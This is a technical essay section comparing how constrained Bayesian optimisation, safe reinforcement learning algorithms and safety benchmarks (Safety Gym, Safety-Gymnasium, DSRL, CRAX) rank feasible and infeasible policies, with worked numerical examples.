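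David Eriksson and Matthias Poloczek's method SCBO (scalable constrained Bayesian optimisation) follows the rule more closely. It searches inside a box centred on the best feasible point so far or, if there is none, on the point with the smallest total violation. It draws a random version of the objective and of each constraint from its models, each consistent with the data so far, and evaluates many candidates on these sampled functions. It then picks the candidate with the best sampled objective among those that satisfy the sampled constraints or, if none do, the one with the smallest total violation.

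SCBO thus applies the feasibility-first rule to guesses. A candidate that is really infeasible can win if the random draw puts it within the limits, which is more likely where the model is uncertain. As the model improves, such mistakes become rarer. The program therefore explores doubtful regions early on without needing a penalty coefficient or a schedule for ε. (A later section covers safe Bayesian optimisation, which tries to avoid infeasible evaluations altogether.)

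### The loss for an infeasible recommendation

At the end of the search, the program recommends one point. If measurements are exact and the program recommends only points it has tested, those measurements show whether the point is feasible. But measurements can be noisy, and some programs recommend the point their model predicts is best, even if it is untested. The benchmark then evaluates the recommended point with the true functions, and a point that looked feasible may turn out to be infeasible.

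The usual loss for a feasible answer is its objective value minus the best feasible value. An infeasible answer may have a lower objective value than any feasible one, so the same formula could give it a negative loss and reward the violation. Researchers therefore assign infeasible answers a different loss, and their choice can determine which method looks best.

In a hypothetical example, a bold method recommends a feasible point with a loss of 1 in 90% of runs and an infeasible point in the other 10%, while a cautious method always recommends a feasible point with a loss of 5. The bold method's infeasible points have objectives 6 below the best feasible value. The worst feasible point has a loss of 30, and the highest objective anywhere in the search space is 90 above the best feasible value.

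| Treatment of infeasible recommendations | Bold method's average loss | Cautious method's average loss | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract as usual (−6) | 0.3 | 5 | Bold |
| Leave those runs out | 1 | 5 | Bold |
| Use the worst feasible value (30) | 3.9 | 5 | Bold |
| Use the highest value anywhere (90) | 9.9 | 5 | Cautious |

The two methods tie when the substituted loss is 41, and their order reverses on either side of that value, just as the order of two solutions reverses at the critical penalty coefficient. Ranking by median loss instead of average loss would also favour the bold method, whose median is 1 whatever number the researchers substitute.

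Eriksson and Poloczek gave infeasible results the largest objective value found on the problem. An infeasible result therefore never scores better than a feasible one, but the penalty depends on which points the methods tried. If the worst point anyone tried had a loss of 30, the bold method would win. If someone added a third method that tried a point with a loss of 90, the cautious method would win, even though the first two methods' results were unchanged. The 2010 competition had the same weakness, since the order of jDEsoco and DCDE depended on an algorithm that finished eighth.

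The loss substituted for an infeasible recommendation also determines how much risk a method should take when recommending a point. Suppose one point has a predicted loss of 1 and an 80% chance of being feasible, and another has a predicted loss of 6 and a 99% chance. If the substituted loss is 20, the riskier point has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8, against 6.14 for the safer one. If it is 90, the expected losses are 18.8 and 6.84. A method that recommends only points with at least a 95% chance of being feasible would pick the safer point in both cases. On the first benchmark it would score worse on average than a method that picked the riskier point, even if its search was just as good, because the score depends on both the search and the final choice.

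Researchers can avoid much of this by publishing the share of feasible recommendations and the average loss among them separately. These figures are 90% and 1 for the bold method, and 100% and 5 for the cautious one. An engineer for whom an unusable design is about as bad as a loss of 20 can then choose the bold method, while one for whom it is as bad as a loss of 60 can choose the cautious one.

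## How safe reinforcement learning algorithms order policies during training

Most safe reinforcement learning algorithms keep one policy and improve it in small steps, so they don't sort a list of candidates as an evolutionary algorithm does. But choosing each step still requires treating some policies as better than others. The two policies from the first section show how the main families differ. X has a return of 2 and an episodic cost of 24.9, while Y has a return of 20 and an episodic cost of 25.4. The cost limit is 25.

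### Return minus λ times the excess cost

Lagrangian methods, also called primal-dual methods, are the most widely used family. They give a policy π the score

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where λ is a number, never negative, called the Lagrange multiplier. X scores 2 + 0.1λ and Y scores 20 − 0.4λ, so the two are equal at λ = 36. Below that value the infeasible Y ranks first, and above it X does.

The multiplier works much like the penalty coefficient R, but a penalty is zero for every feasible solution, while the Lagrangian score keeps rising as the cost falls further below the limit. The multiplier can therefore change the order of feasible policies too. Suppose a third policy, Z, has a return of 1 and a cost of 5.

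| λ | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20 | 1 | Y, X, Z |
| 0.5 | 2.05 | 19.8 | 11 | Y, Z, X |
| 10 | 3 | 16 | 201 | Z, Y, X |
| 50 | 7 | 0 | 1,001 | Z, X, Y |

The feasibility-first rule ranks X first, then Z, then Y. No value of λ puts X first, because X beats Y only when λ is above 36 and beats Z only when λ is below about 0.05.

This is less of a fault than it seems, because the limit applies to the average cost. A robot that follows Y in 98% of its episodes and Z in the other 2% has an average cost just under 25 and an average return of about 19.6, which is far better than X. X never ranks first in the Lagrangian order because this kind of mixture beats it, even though someone who has to deploy only one of the three policies would want X.

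### Why the cost swings around the limit

The algorithm adjusts λ during training. After each round it estimates the current policy's cost and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d)),

where α is a learning rate. If the cost is over the limit, λ rises and violations become more expensive. If the cost is under the limit, λ falls.

Suppose X and Y are the only policies, α is 0.1 and λ starts at zero. The algorithm initially ranks Y higher. Y's cost is 0.4 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.04 per update and reaches 36 after 900 updates. The algorithm then switches to X, whose cost is 0.1 under the limit, and λ falls by 0.01 per update until Y ranks higher again. From then on, the algorithm uses Y for about one update in five and X for the rest. The average cost over time is exactly 25, although the algorithm keeps returning to Y, which is infeasible.

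A real policy changes gradually, which makes the swings larger. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit of 25, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to that level. By then λ is higher than necessary, and it pushes the cost well below the limit before λ comes down. Once λ is low again, the cost climbs back over the limit.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports such over- and under-correction in simulated robots. One four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose faster than λ could adjust. Starting with a high λ isn't a good remedy. A simpler robot trained with λ starting at 1,000 met its limit but could lose a lot of return. In the example with X and Y, λ would need 96,400 updates to fall from 1,000 to 36.

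A better remedy is to change how λ is updated. The standard rule uses only the accumulated sum of past excesses. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes PID Lagrangian methods, which borrow from the proportional, integral, derivative (PID) controllers used in engineering. They add a term proportional to the current excess, which damps oscillations, and can add another based on how fast the cost is rising, which can prevent overshoot. At any moment the algorithm still ranks policies by return minus λ times cost, but λ reaches a suitable value sooner.

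Keeping λ fixed would avoid the oscillations but require finding the right value. On one task, Achiam and colleagues found that setting λ to 1 produced policies that collected reward at a very high constraint cost, while setting it to 5 produced policies that never learned to collect any reward.

Random errors in the cost estimate have little effect on this family of algorithms. If α is 0.1, an estimate that is too high by 1 moves λ by only 0.1, and later errors in the other direction cancel it out. Consistent errors don't cancel out, so if the cost limit is 25 and every estimate is 1 too low, the algorithm will settle around a true cost of 26. The theoretical guarantees cover the end of training, and Achiam and colleagues point out that earlier policies may violate the constraint.

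### CPO: the best feasible policy nearby

Achiam and colleagues instead proposed constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep every policy during training close to the limit or below it. At each update, CPO considers only policies in a trust region, which contains those whose action probabilities differ from the current policy's by at most a small amount δ on average.

CPO runs some episodes with the current policy and uses them to predict the return and cost of its neighbours. The prediction assumes that a new policy will visit the same states as the old one and differ only in what it does there. The algorithm then chooses as follows:

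1. If the trust region contains policies with a predicted cost within the limit, CPO proposes the one with the highest predicted return.
2. If it contains none, CPO ignores the return and proposes a recovery step that only reduces the cost.
3. Because both calculations are approximate, CPO checks the proposal against its sampled estimates and shortens the step if necessary.

This is very close to the feasibility-first rule, except that it relies on predictions and compares only policies in a small neighbourhood. If X and Y are both in the trust region and the predictions are accurate, the algorithm chooses X, however much return Y offers. If the current policy has a cost of 60 and the lowest cost in the trust region is 55, the algorithm moves to the policy with a cost of 55. It does not consider feasible policies outside the trust region.

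An infeasible policy can win if its predicted cost is too low. An error of 0.5 is enough for Y, whose cost would then look the same as X's. CPO has a theoretical bound on how far such an error can take it. The new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest average change in cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one action instead of the old one.

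The bound is often too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the discounted cost to exceed its limit by 140. If each unsafe step costs 1, an endless episode in which every step is unsafe has a discounted cost of only 100. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably keeps every policy feasible if the first one is, but its steps would be too small in practice.

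The experiments are therefore more informative than the bound. CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit in the two tasks with the simplest robot and approximately enforced it in the others. Some of this compliance came from a safety margin, because in most tasks the algorithm constrained an inflated cost that included the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a method that first takes a step to improve the return, ignoring the constraint, and then moves to the closest policy that satisfies it. It therefore orders feasible policies by their distance from the policy reached in the first step, which may itself violate the constraint. This order depends on how the method measures distance, and different measures worked better on different tasks.

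Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) adds a logarithm of the remaining distance to the limit to the objective. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit and is undefined beyond the limit, so an infeasible policy such as Y has no score. An infeasible policy can never rank above a feasible one, but the algorithm can't rank two infeasible policies against each other. Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) note in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* that IPO has to start from a feasible policy.

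### CRPO: one criterion at a time

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) introduced constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), which has no multiplier and can start from any policy. Each update begins by estimating the current policy's cost. If the estimate is at most d + η, where η is a small tolerance, the algorithm adds the policy to a list and takes one step towards a higher return. Otherwise, it takes one step towards a lower cost. With several constraints, it picks any one whose estimated cost exceeds its limit by more than η and takes a step to reduce that cost.

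As in Deb's three comparisons, the return matters only when the cost is acceptable. The tolerance η works like ε in the ε-constrained method. With η = 0, the algorithm raises the return at X and lowers the cost at Y. With η = 0.5, it treats both as feasible and prefers Y.

But CRPO chooses a direction for the next policy update, whereas Deb's rule compares two finished candidates. A step from the feasible policy X towards a higher return may end at an infeasible policy. Deb's rule would keep X, but CRPO accepts the new policy and corrects the violation in later steps, so it tends to cross back and forth over the constraint limit.

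Estimation error has a large effect on single decisions near the limit. Suppose η is zero and the cost estimate has a standard error of 1. At Y, the estimate will fall within the limit about 34% of the time, and the algorithm will pursue more return even though the policy is infeasible. At X, it will unnecessarily reduce the cost 46% of the time. Each mistake affects only one small step, so many of them cancel out. But a consistent bias in the estimates shifts the effective limit, as it does with Lagrangian methods.

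After training, CRPO returns a policy drawn at random from its list. Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average shortfall in return and the average violation across the list are at most proportional to 1/√T after T updates, given a suitable η that shrinks as T grows. Halving this bound takes four times as many updates. For an earlier Lagrangian method, the comparable bound on violation is proportional to 1/T^¼, so halving it takes 16 times as many. If the policy is a neural network, CRPO's bound has another term that shrinks only as the network gets wider, and halving that term takes a network roughly 256 times as wide.

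The random draw makes the proof possible, but it is an odd way to choose a final policy. The list may contain policies from early in training, and any policy on it may exceed the limit by η plus the error in its estimate. A user would do better to test several policies from the list and choose among them with a safety margin.

Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a Lagrangian method on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part arm. Each task had two constraints. CRPO's costs fell below their limits much faster, and its returns were higher. They attribute this to the Lagrangian multiplier's delay in adjusting, since it can stay high long after the policy has met the constraint. They tuned the Lagrangian method's learning rate for each task but used η = 0.5 for CRPO in both, so the comparison was not biased against the Lagrangian method. However, results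 from two small tasks are weak evidence that CRPO is better in general.

These orders remain standard. Tomilin and colleagues' 2026 benchmark includes CRPO, a Lagrangian method, its PID version and a trust-region method called FOCOPS. It also includes P3O, which raises a penalty coefficient step by step while the policy violates the constraint. PPO-Sauté instead adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes, so the agent can act differently in the same place depending on how much cost it has already incurred. Comparing average costs alone doesn't capture this behaviour.

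### Ranking a sample of policies

Some algorithms sort policies explicitly. The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over policies, such as a bell curve for each weight of a neural network. It draws a sample of policies, tests them, selects the best, called the elite, and shifts the distribution towards them. Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the selection step to problems with a constraint.

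The user chooses the elite's share of the sample, say 20%. If at least 20% of the sampled policies are feasible, the elite consists of the feasible policies with the highest returns. Otherwise, it consists of the policies with the lowest costs, whatever their returns. This rule always selects the same policies as the feasibility-first rule, because when too few policies are feasible, those with the lowest costs are all the feasible ones plus the infeasible ones closest to satisfying the constraint.

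The next step departs from that rule, because it weights each elite policy by its return when updating the distribution. Suppose the sample has ten policies, so the elite has two places. X is the only feasible policy, Y has the next lowest cost, and the other eight cost over 30. X and Y form the elite, and Y gets 20/22 of the weight, or 91%, which is ten times as much as X. If the sample also contained Z, then Z and X would fill both places and Y would have no influence. An infeasible policy can therefore outweigh a feasible one only when there are too few feasible policies to fill the elite.

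Wen and Topcu tested the method on a simulated robot that had to navigate to a goal region using only local sensors. They used four combinations of objective and constraint. One required the robot, in at least half of its episodes, to reach the goal without entering a bad region. Whether the robot succeeds at this depends on the whole episode, so an algorithm can't compute it by adding up values from separate steps.

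The cross-entropy method started from infeasible policies and found feasible ones in all four experiments. CPO needed far more samples or settled on an infeasible policy. In one experiment, Wen and Topcu also started both methods from a feasible policy. CPO quickly left the feasible set, possibly because of errors in its estimates. The cross-entropy method also left it, but returned much sooner. Selecting feasible policies first therefore doesn't keep the search feasible, because the next policies are sampled from a distribution that may include infeasible ones.

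A conference reviewer of *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* doubted that a single type of task could show a general advantage over CPO, and asked for a comparison with a Lagrangian version of the cross-entropy method. That comparison would have isolated the effect of the ranking rule, since CPO also differs in how it searches. Wen and Topcu expect their method to need more samples than gradient-based ones, especially for high-dimensional systems.

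Estimation error is a greater danger here than in methods that take small steps. A noisy feasibility test lets some infeasible policies pass by chance, and if they have higher returns than the feasible ones, they rank at the top of the elite.

Wen and Topcu prove that, under certain conditions, the distribution converges with probability 1. One condition is that the sample size keeps growing, which reduces errors in the estimated selection thresholds. The distribution may converge on a policy that is only locally optimal, and the proof does not limit violations before convergence.

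Diouane, Lucchi and Patil (2022), in *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization*, deal with noisy estimates more directly. They prove that their evolutionary method converges when it has only estimates of the objective and the constraints. The method uses a "sufficient decrease" condition, which counts an apparent improvement only if it reaches a minimum size. This keeps the search from following tiny gains, which are the most likely to be due to noise.

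### When two parts of an algorithm disagree

Evolutionary reinforcement learning combines a population of policies with a separate learner. The policies act in the environment, and the learner trains on their recorded experiences. The evolutionary part keeps the best policies and alters the others, and the learner's policy occasionally replaces the worst one. The algorithm therefore orders policies in two places, and the two orders can conflict.

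Hu and colleagues found such a conflict when they added a penalty for cost to the learner's reward but let the evolutionary part of the algorithm rank policies by reward alone. With penalty coefficients of 1 to 100, a simulated running robot's constraint violation fell and then rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 training steps. They explain that the evolutionary part kept selecting policies that ignored the constraint, and experience from these policies filled the memory from which the learner trained.

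Their own algorithm, evolutionary constrained reinforcement learning (ECRL), applies the constraint both when ranking the population and when training the learner. It sorts the population by stochastic ranking, with the squared excess cost as the violation. If the probability of comparing by return is 0.45, as Runarsson and Yao recommended, Y beats X in 45% of direct comparisons. The learner uses a Lagrangian order, in which Y beats X whenever λ is below 36. The two parts can still rank a pair of policies differently, but both now favour lower costs to some extent.

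Hu and colleagues tested ECRL on five simulated robots that had to move well while keeping their average motor torque below 0.4. They trained each algorithm for a million steps.

| Robot | Which algorithms met the limit |
|---|---|
| Ant | All of those tested |
| Hopper | Only ECRL |
| Swimmer | Only ECRL |
| HalfCheetah | None, but ECRL had the smallest violation |
| Walker2d | None, but ECRL had the smallest violation |

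Hu and colleagues then removed the multipliers and stochastic ranking in separate tests. In both cases, the algorithm did poorly on every robot except the ant. This supports their explanation, since either change leaves one part of the algorithm that does not account for cost. However, even the full version ended with an infeasible policy in two of the five tasks, and they offer no proof that it converges to a feasible one.

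Stochastic ranking also reduces the effect of estimation error. If a noisy test makes a good feasible policy look slightly infeasible, the strict rule ranks it below every policy that looks feasible. Under stochastic ranking, it still wins 45% of its comparisons with feasible policies that have lower returns. Similarly, an infeasible policy that looks feasible gains less from the error than it would under the strict rule.

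A more recent variant, described in *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, trains policies on many instances of a transport-scheduling problem, some of which may be harder than others. It groups the policies by the instance they faced, applies stochastic ranking within each group and uses each policy's rank as its fitness. A policy that met its constraints on an easy instance therefore doesn't automatically rank above one that narrowly failed on a hard instance.

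## How safe reinforcement learning benchmarks rank trained policies

Benchmarks rank the final policies that the algorithms produce in training. X and Y are now candidates for use on a robot, so the reason for tolerating an infeasible policy during the search no longer applies. Most benchmarks rank X first because its cost of 24.9 is under the limit of 25, although Y has ten times the return.

### The rules of Safety Gym

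In 2019, Ray and colleagues used two rules to compare agents in Safety Gym, and later benchmarks largely kept the first:

- All agents that fail the constraints are "strictly worse" than all agents that satisfy them.
- Among agents that satisfy them after equally long training, one ranks above another only if it dominates it on return and cost rate.

The cost rate covers all of training, so the final policy's episodic cost matters only for the first rule. This fits Ray and colleagues' argument that lowering the cost beyond a saturation point does not usefully improve safety.

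These rules leave more pairs unranked than Deb's. If one feasible agent has a higher return and another has a lower cost rate, neither dominates. The rules also don't rank infeasible agents against each other, so an agent with a cost of 26 and one with a cost of 260 both count as failures. Ray and colleagues say that other comparison rules will suit other situations.

To compare algorithms over many environments, they divide each result by that of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning algorithm that ignores cost. The normalised violation is

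max(0, J_c − d) / (J_c of PPO − d),

so 0 means that a policy met the limit and 1 means that it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. The table shows averages over 18 environments, with three training runs in each and a limit of 25. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) also ignores cost, and the two Lagrangian versions add a multiplier to the standard algorithms.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
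|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO kept 78% of PPO's return but 59% of its excess cost. PPO-Lagrangian kept 24% of the return but removed almost all the excess cost, and it ranks above CPO. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher return but a higher cost rate.

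All five algorithms would fail the first rule if it were read literally, since none has an average violation of exactly zero. Ray and colleagues therefore accept an average "within noise of zero". This allowance is necessary because the formula counts costs above the limit without offsetting them with costs below it. Suppose an algorithm's measured costs scatter around the limit of 25 with a standard deviation of 5. Its average excess is then about 2, and if PPO's cost is 100, its normalised violation is 2/75, or 0.027. The average can't show whether PPO-Lagrangian's 0.026 came from this harmless scatter or from perfect compliance in 17 environments and nearly half of PPO's excess in the other one.

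On the six environments with the four-legged Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was 0.0. CPO's was 0.552, but its violation was 1.065, slightly worse than that of PPO, which is trained without regard for safety. The rule ranks PPO-Lagrangian first, which is reasonable if the alternative is less safe than PPO. But a user would reject both, and Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn to walk safely at all.

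### Safety-Gymnasium

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the Safety Gym tasks and colour-codes the results. It divides each return by PPO's and each cost by the limit, so a normalised cost of 1 is exactly at the limit. It shows policies that exceed the limit in grey, those that comply in black, and the compliant policy with the highest return in green. X's normalised cost is 0.996 and Y's is 1.016, so Y would be grey regardless of its return.

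The single-robot results cover eight constrained algorithms on 26 tasks. On one task, in which a simple robot has to press buttons, only a PID Lagrangian method stayed within the limit, at 0.84 times the limit, and its normalised return was 0.00. TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.27 but exceeded the limit by 29%. The green rule therefore marks the PID Lagrangian policy as the best, despite its zero return. When a model race car had to press the buttons, all eight algorithms exceeded the limit, so no policy could be marked as best. Deb's third comparison would still have picked the policy closest to the limit, at 1.19 times the limit.

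When Ji and colleagues check their own implementations of some algorithms against other people's, they use a different score, the average normalised return divided by the average normalised cost. Applied to single policies, this ratio would rank Y first, then Z (with a return of 1 and a cost of 5), and X last. The ratio ignores whether a policy meets the limit, and a policy with half the return and half the cost of another gets the same score. It can also grow without bound as the cost approaches zero, even if the robot hardly moves. It is therefore a poor basis for choosing a policy, although it can help to spot a faulty implementation.

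Averaging costs across tasks can also hide violations. Ji and colleagues report that all the constrained algorithms had average costs within the limit on the six velocity tasks, in which robots must move forward without going too fast. TRPO-Lagrangian's average was 0.98 times the limit, but its cost on the humanoid robot was 2.38 times the limit, which low costs on other robots offset. Safety Gym's formula prevents this by counting every cost within the limit as zero violation before averaging.

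### Learning from recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and doesn't act in the environment during training. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DSRL, a collection of such recordings for 38 tasks, from robot control to driving. Researchers test the resulting policies in a simulator and score them with two formulas, which *FAWAC* (2024) gives as

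R = (R_π − R_min) / (R_max − R_min) and C = C_π / κ.

Here R_π and C_π are the policy's total reward and cost per episode, R_min and R_max are constants for the task, and κ is the cost limit. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) prints safe agents in bold and the safe agent with the highest reward in blue. It sets κ to 10, 20 and 40 for two groups of tasks and to 20, 40 and 80 for a third, and averages the normalised results.

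Testing several limits shows whether an algorithm can adapt to them, but averaging the results hides much of that information. Suppose an algorithm has costs of 15, 10 and 20 under limits of 10, 20 and 40. Its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.83, so it counts as safe despite exceeding the tightest limit by half. A second algorithm with a cost of 18 under every limit also meets two of the three, but its average is 1.05, so it counts as unsafe. Reporting the three results separately would avoid this.

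Researchers can also make the test harder by lowering the limits. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses limits of 10 and 5, with three training runs and 20 test episodes for each. Its method uses information about which states are safe, but the paper notes that the DSRL score measures only the average cost of an episode, not safety in each state.

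### Wins and safety rates in CRAX

In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues tested eight algorithms on eight base tasks at three difficulty levels each, for a total of 24 tasks. They trained ten policies per algorithm on each task and averaged the results. An algorithm is safe on a task if its average cost is below 25, and the safe algorithm with the highest reward wins the task. The last column below shows the number of wins for the same policies when the limit is raised to 25.5.

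| Algorithm | Wins | Tasks on which it was safe | Wins with a limit of 25.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 5 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 1 |
| PPO, ignoring cost | 2 | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with PID Lagrangian | 1 | 79% | 1 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 25% | 1 |

The two measures rank the algorithms very differently. P3O had the most wins but broke the limit on seven tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian broke it on one and rarely had the best reward. A user who must choose one algorithm without testing it might prefer PPO-Lagrangian, but someone who can train all eight and discard the unsafe policies has more reason to include P3O.

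Unconstrained PPO has as many wins as PPO-Lagrangian because the limit has no effect on some tasks. PPO won on the easiest version of a task in which a humanoid robot must move under a low ceiling, with a cost of 20.2, and on a walking task, with a cost of 21.8. Both times, it could pursue reward without exceeding the limit. Results on such tasks measure how well algorithms learn to collect reward, and are weak evidence of how well they handle constraints.

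### A tenth of a unit of cost

Algorithms that train towards a cost limit tend to end up very close to it, so small differences decide the ranking. On the easiest version of Point Goal, where a simple robot travels between goals while avoiding hazards, five of the seven constrained algorithms had costs between 24.8 and 25.2. FOCOPS had a reward of 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was over the limit of 25. It therefore ranked below PPO-Lagrangian, which had a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9, and below another policy with a reward of 27.1 and a cost of 10.2.

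With a limit of 25.5, three of the 24 tasks would have a different winner. FOCOPS would win Point Goal but lose two other tasks to CRPO, whose costs on them were 25.0 and 25.3. CRPO would count as safe on 75% of tasks instead of 58%. These figures come only from reclassifying existing policies. If Tomilin and colleagues had trained the algorithms for a limit of 25.5, many costs would have risen too, and different policies might have ended up just over the limit.

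The recount shows how much of the table depends on differences of about 1% in cost, but not that CRPO should be credited with five wins. P3O's lead depends less on such differences, because all eight of its wins had costs of 23.5 or less and no better competitor qualified under the higher limit.

### Compliant policies that achieve nothing

A robot can often avoid unsafe steps by hardly doing anything. In the hardest level of CRAX's Spider Lift task, a six-legged robot must walk with four feet off the ground. P3O won with a reward of 0.1 and a cost of 1.4. The other safe algorithms had rewards of 0.0, while three unsafe ones had rewards of 15.6 to 17.5 and costs of 107 to 136. P3O's win counts as much as FOCOPS's win on the middle level of Point Goal, where the reward was 73.3.

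Such policies also raise the safety rates, including the 83% for FOCOPS in the table. FOCOPS was safe on 20 tasks, but nine of those were versions of Spider Lift and two other walking tasks on which it learned very little. Its reward on the easiest humanoid velocity task was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian.

The strict rule is right to reject the spider policies that exceeded the limit several times over, but "win" is the wrong word for a policy with a reward of 0.1. A benchmark could also require a minimum reward, such as half the best reward that any safe algorithm has reached on an easier version of the task. If no policy met both requirements, the task would have no winner, which would be more informative to researchers than naming that policy the winner.

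### Luck in testing and luck in training

Costs vary from episode to episode, so even a correct rule can rank two policies wrongly. Suppose the costs of X and Y both have a standard deviation of 20 and a tester runs each policy for 128 episodes. The standard error of each average is 20/√128, or about 1.8. X's true average cost is 0.1 below the limit and Y's is 0.4 above it. If the errors are normally distributed, X has a 48% chance of failing the test and Y has a 41% chance of passing.

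| Test result | Probability | Ranked first by the feasibility-first rule |
|---|---|---|
| X passes, Y fails | 31% | X |
| Both pass | 21% | Y |
| X fails, Y passes | 20% | Y |
| Both fail | 28% | The one with the lower measured cost |

The test classifies both policies correctly only 31% of the time. Y ranks first whenever it passes, because its return is higher, and in nearly half of the cases where both policies fail. Overall, the rule would rank Y, the infeasible policy, first in about 54% of such tests.

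Running more episodes would solve this problem. Reducing Y's chance of passing to 5% would take about 6,800 episodes, and reducing X's chance of failing to 5% would take about 108,000. CRAX can simulate about a million steps per second on Point Goal, so 108,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each would take about two minutes. A tester using a real robot or a slow simulator may have to accept that the two policies are too close to tell apart.

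Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce very different policies if they use different seeds, the values from which a program generates its random numbers. Testing one policy for longer doesn't remove this variation. Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on the eight easiest tasks and measured how the precision of the average result depended on the number of seeds. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five.

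The main results used ten seeds, which reduced the uncertainty to about 5% on the most predictable tasks, including Point Goal, and left it at about 30% on the least predictable. If the 5% applies to Point Goal's costs, an average of 25 has an interval of roughly 23.8 to 26.2, which is much wider than the gap between FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian's win on Point Goal is therefore weak evidence that it is the better choice.

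Using three seeds, as Ray and colleagues did and as is common in DSRL work, can also give false confidence. On two CRAX tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

A user deploys one policy, and an average over seeds doesn't show how many of the policies are safe. If five runs end with a cost of 15 and five with 34, the average is 24.5 and CRAX counts the algorithm as safe, although half of its policies break the limit. If nine runs end at 10 and one at 200, the average is 29, so the algorithm counts as unsafe even though nine of its ten policies stay within the limit. The feasibility rate from the optimisation competitions would separate these cases.

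*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to what a user needs. For each of ten seeds, it selects one saved version of the policy using short tests of ten episodes, then runs that version for 1,000 episodes. The second test matters because a version may do well in ten episodes by luck. The paper reports the share of episodes in which every state met every constraint. It also reports the lowest such share for any seed and the largest violation in all 10,000 episodes, so averaging can't hide a single bad policy.

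An algorithm's settings can matter as much as its method for handling constraints. In CRAX, FOCOPS won the easiest version of Point Push, in which the robot pushes a block, with a reward of 64.3. Tomilin and colleagues later lowered a general PPO setting, which limits how far the policy can change in one update, from 0.3 to 0.1. PPO-Lagrangian's reward on this task rose from 25.3 to 81.2, at a cost of 24.9. The test used only three seeds, but with a gain that large PPO-Lagrangian would probably have beaten FOCOPS. Ray and colleagues likewise warn that their hand-tuned settings don't show the best each algorithm can do.

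### The case for a strict limit

The jump at 25 is easier to defend because researchers know the limit before they start training. If a policy ends up with a cost of 25.4, they could have trained it towards a slightly lower target. A small change is often enough to meet the limit, as with the mixture of Y and Z in the previous section, and a benchmark that rejects Y encourages researchers to make such changes.

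Under a strict limit, a high return also can't make up for a violation. If exceeding the limit slightly could earn a higher rank, algorithm designers would have a reason to do it, and readers could no longer assume that a highly ranked policy met the limit. A strict limit also means that designers don't have to search for a suitable penalty, since, as Ray and colleagues point out, nobody can calculate in advance which trade-off between reward and cost will produce a given level of safety.

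These are good reasons to require compliance when the limit represents a real requirement, but they are weaker when it is a default value. Nothing in the Safety Gym tasks makes 25 the point at which extra safety becomes worthless, and the same number can't be that point for a robot arm, a spider and a humanoid alike. CRAX uses 25 mainly to give every algorithm the same problem. A ranking can measure how well the algorithms solved that problem, but an engineer with a different limit will need other results.

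### Several limits and whole curves

One remedy is to train each algorithm under several limits and publish all the results. Tomilin and colleagues did this for PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. The algorithm adapted to each limit, and lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward far more than raising it to 35 increased it.

With enough limits, the results form a curve that shows the return available at each level of cost. Suppose algorithm M earns returns of 10, 20 and 22 under the three limits and algorithm N earns 16, 18 and 19. A benchmark with a limit of 25 ranks M first, but a user who needs a cost below 15 would do better with N. The curves cross, so the better algorithm depends on the user's limit, which a single ranking would not show.

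The main drawback is computation, since every new limit requires new training runs. Fast simulators shorten these runs considerably. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full evaluation, which took two weeks on one graphics processor, would have taken almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

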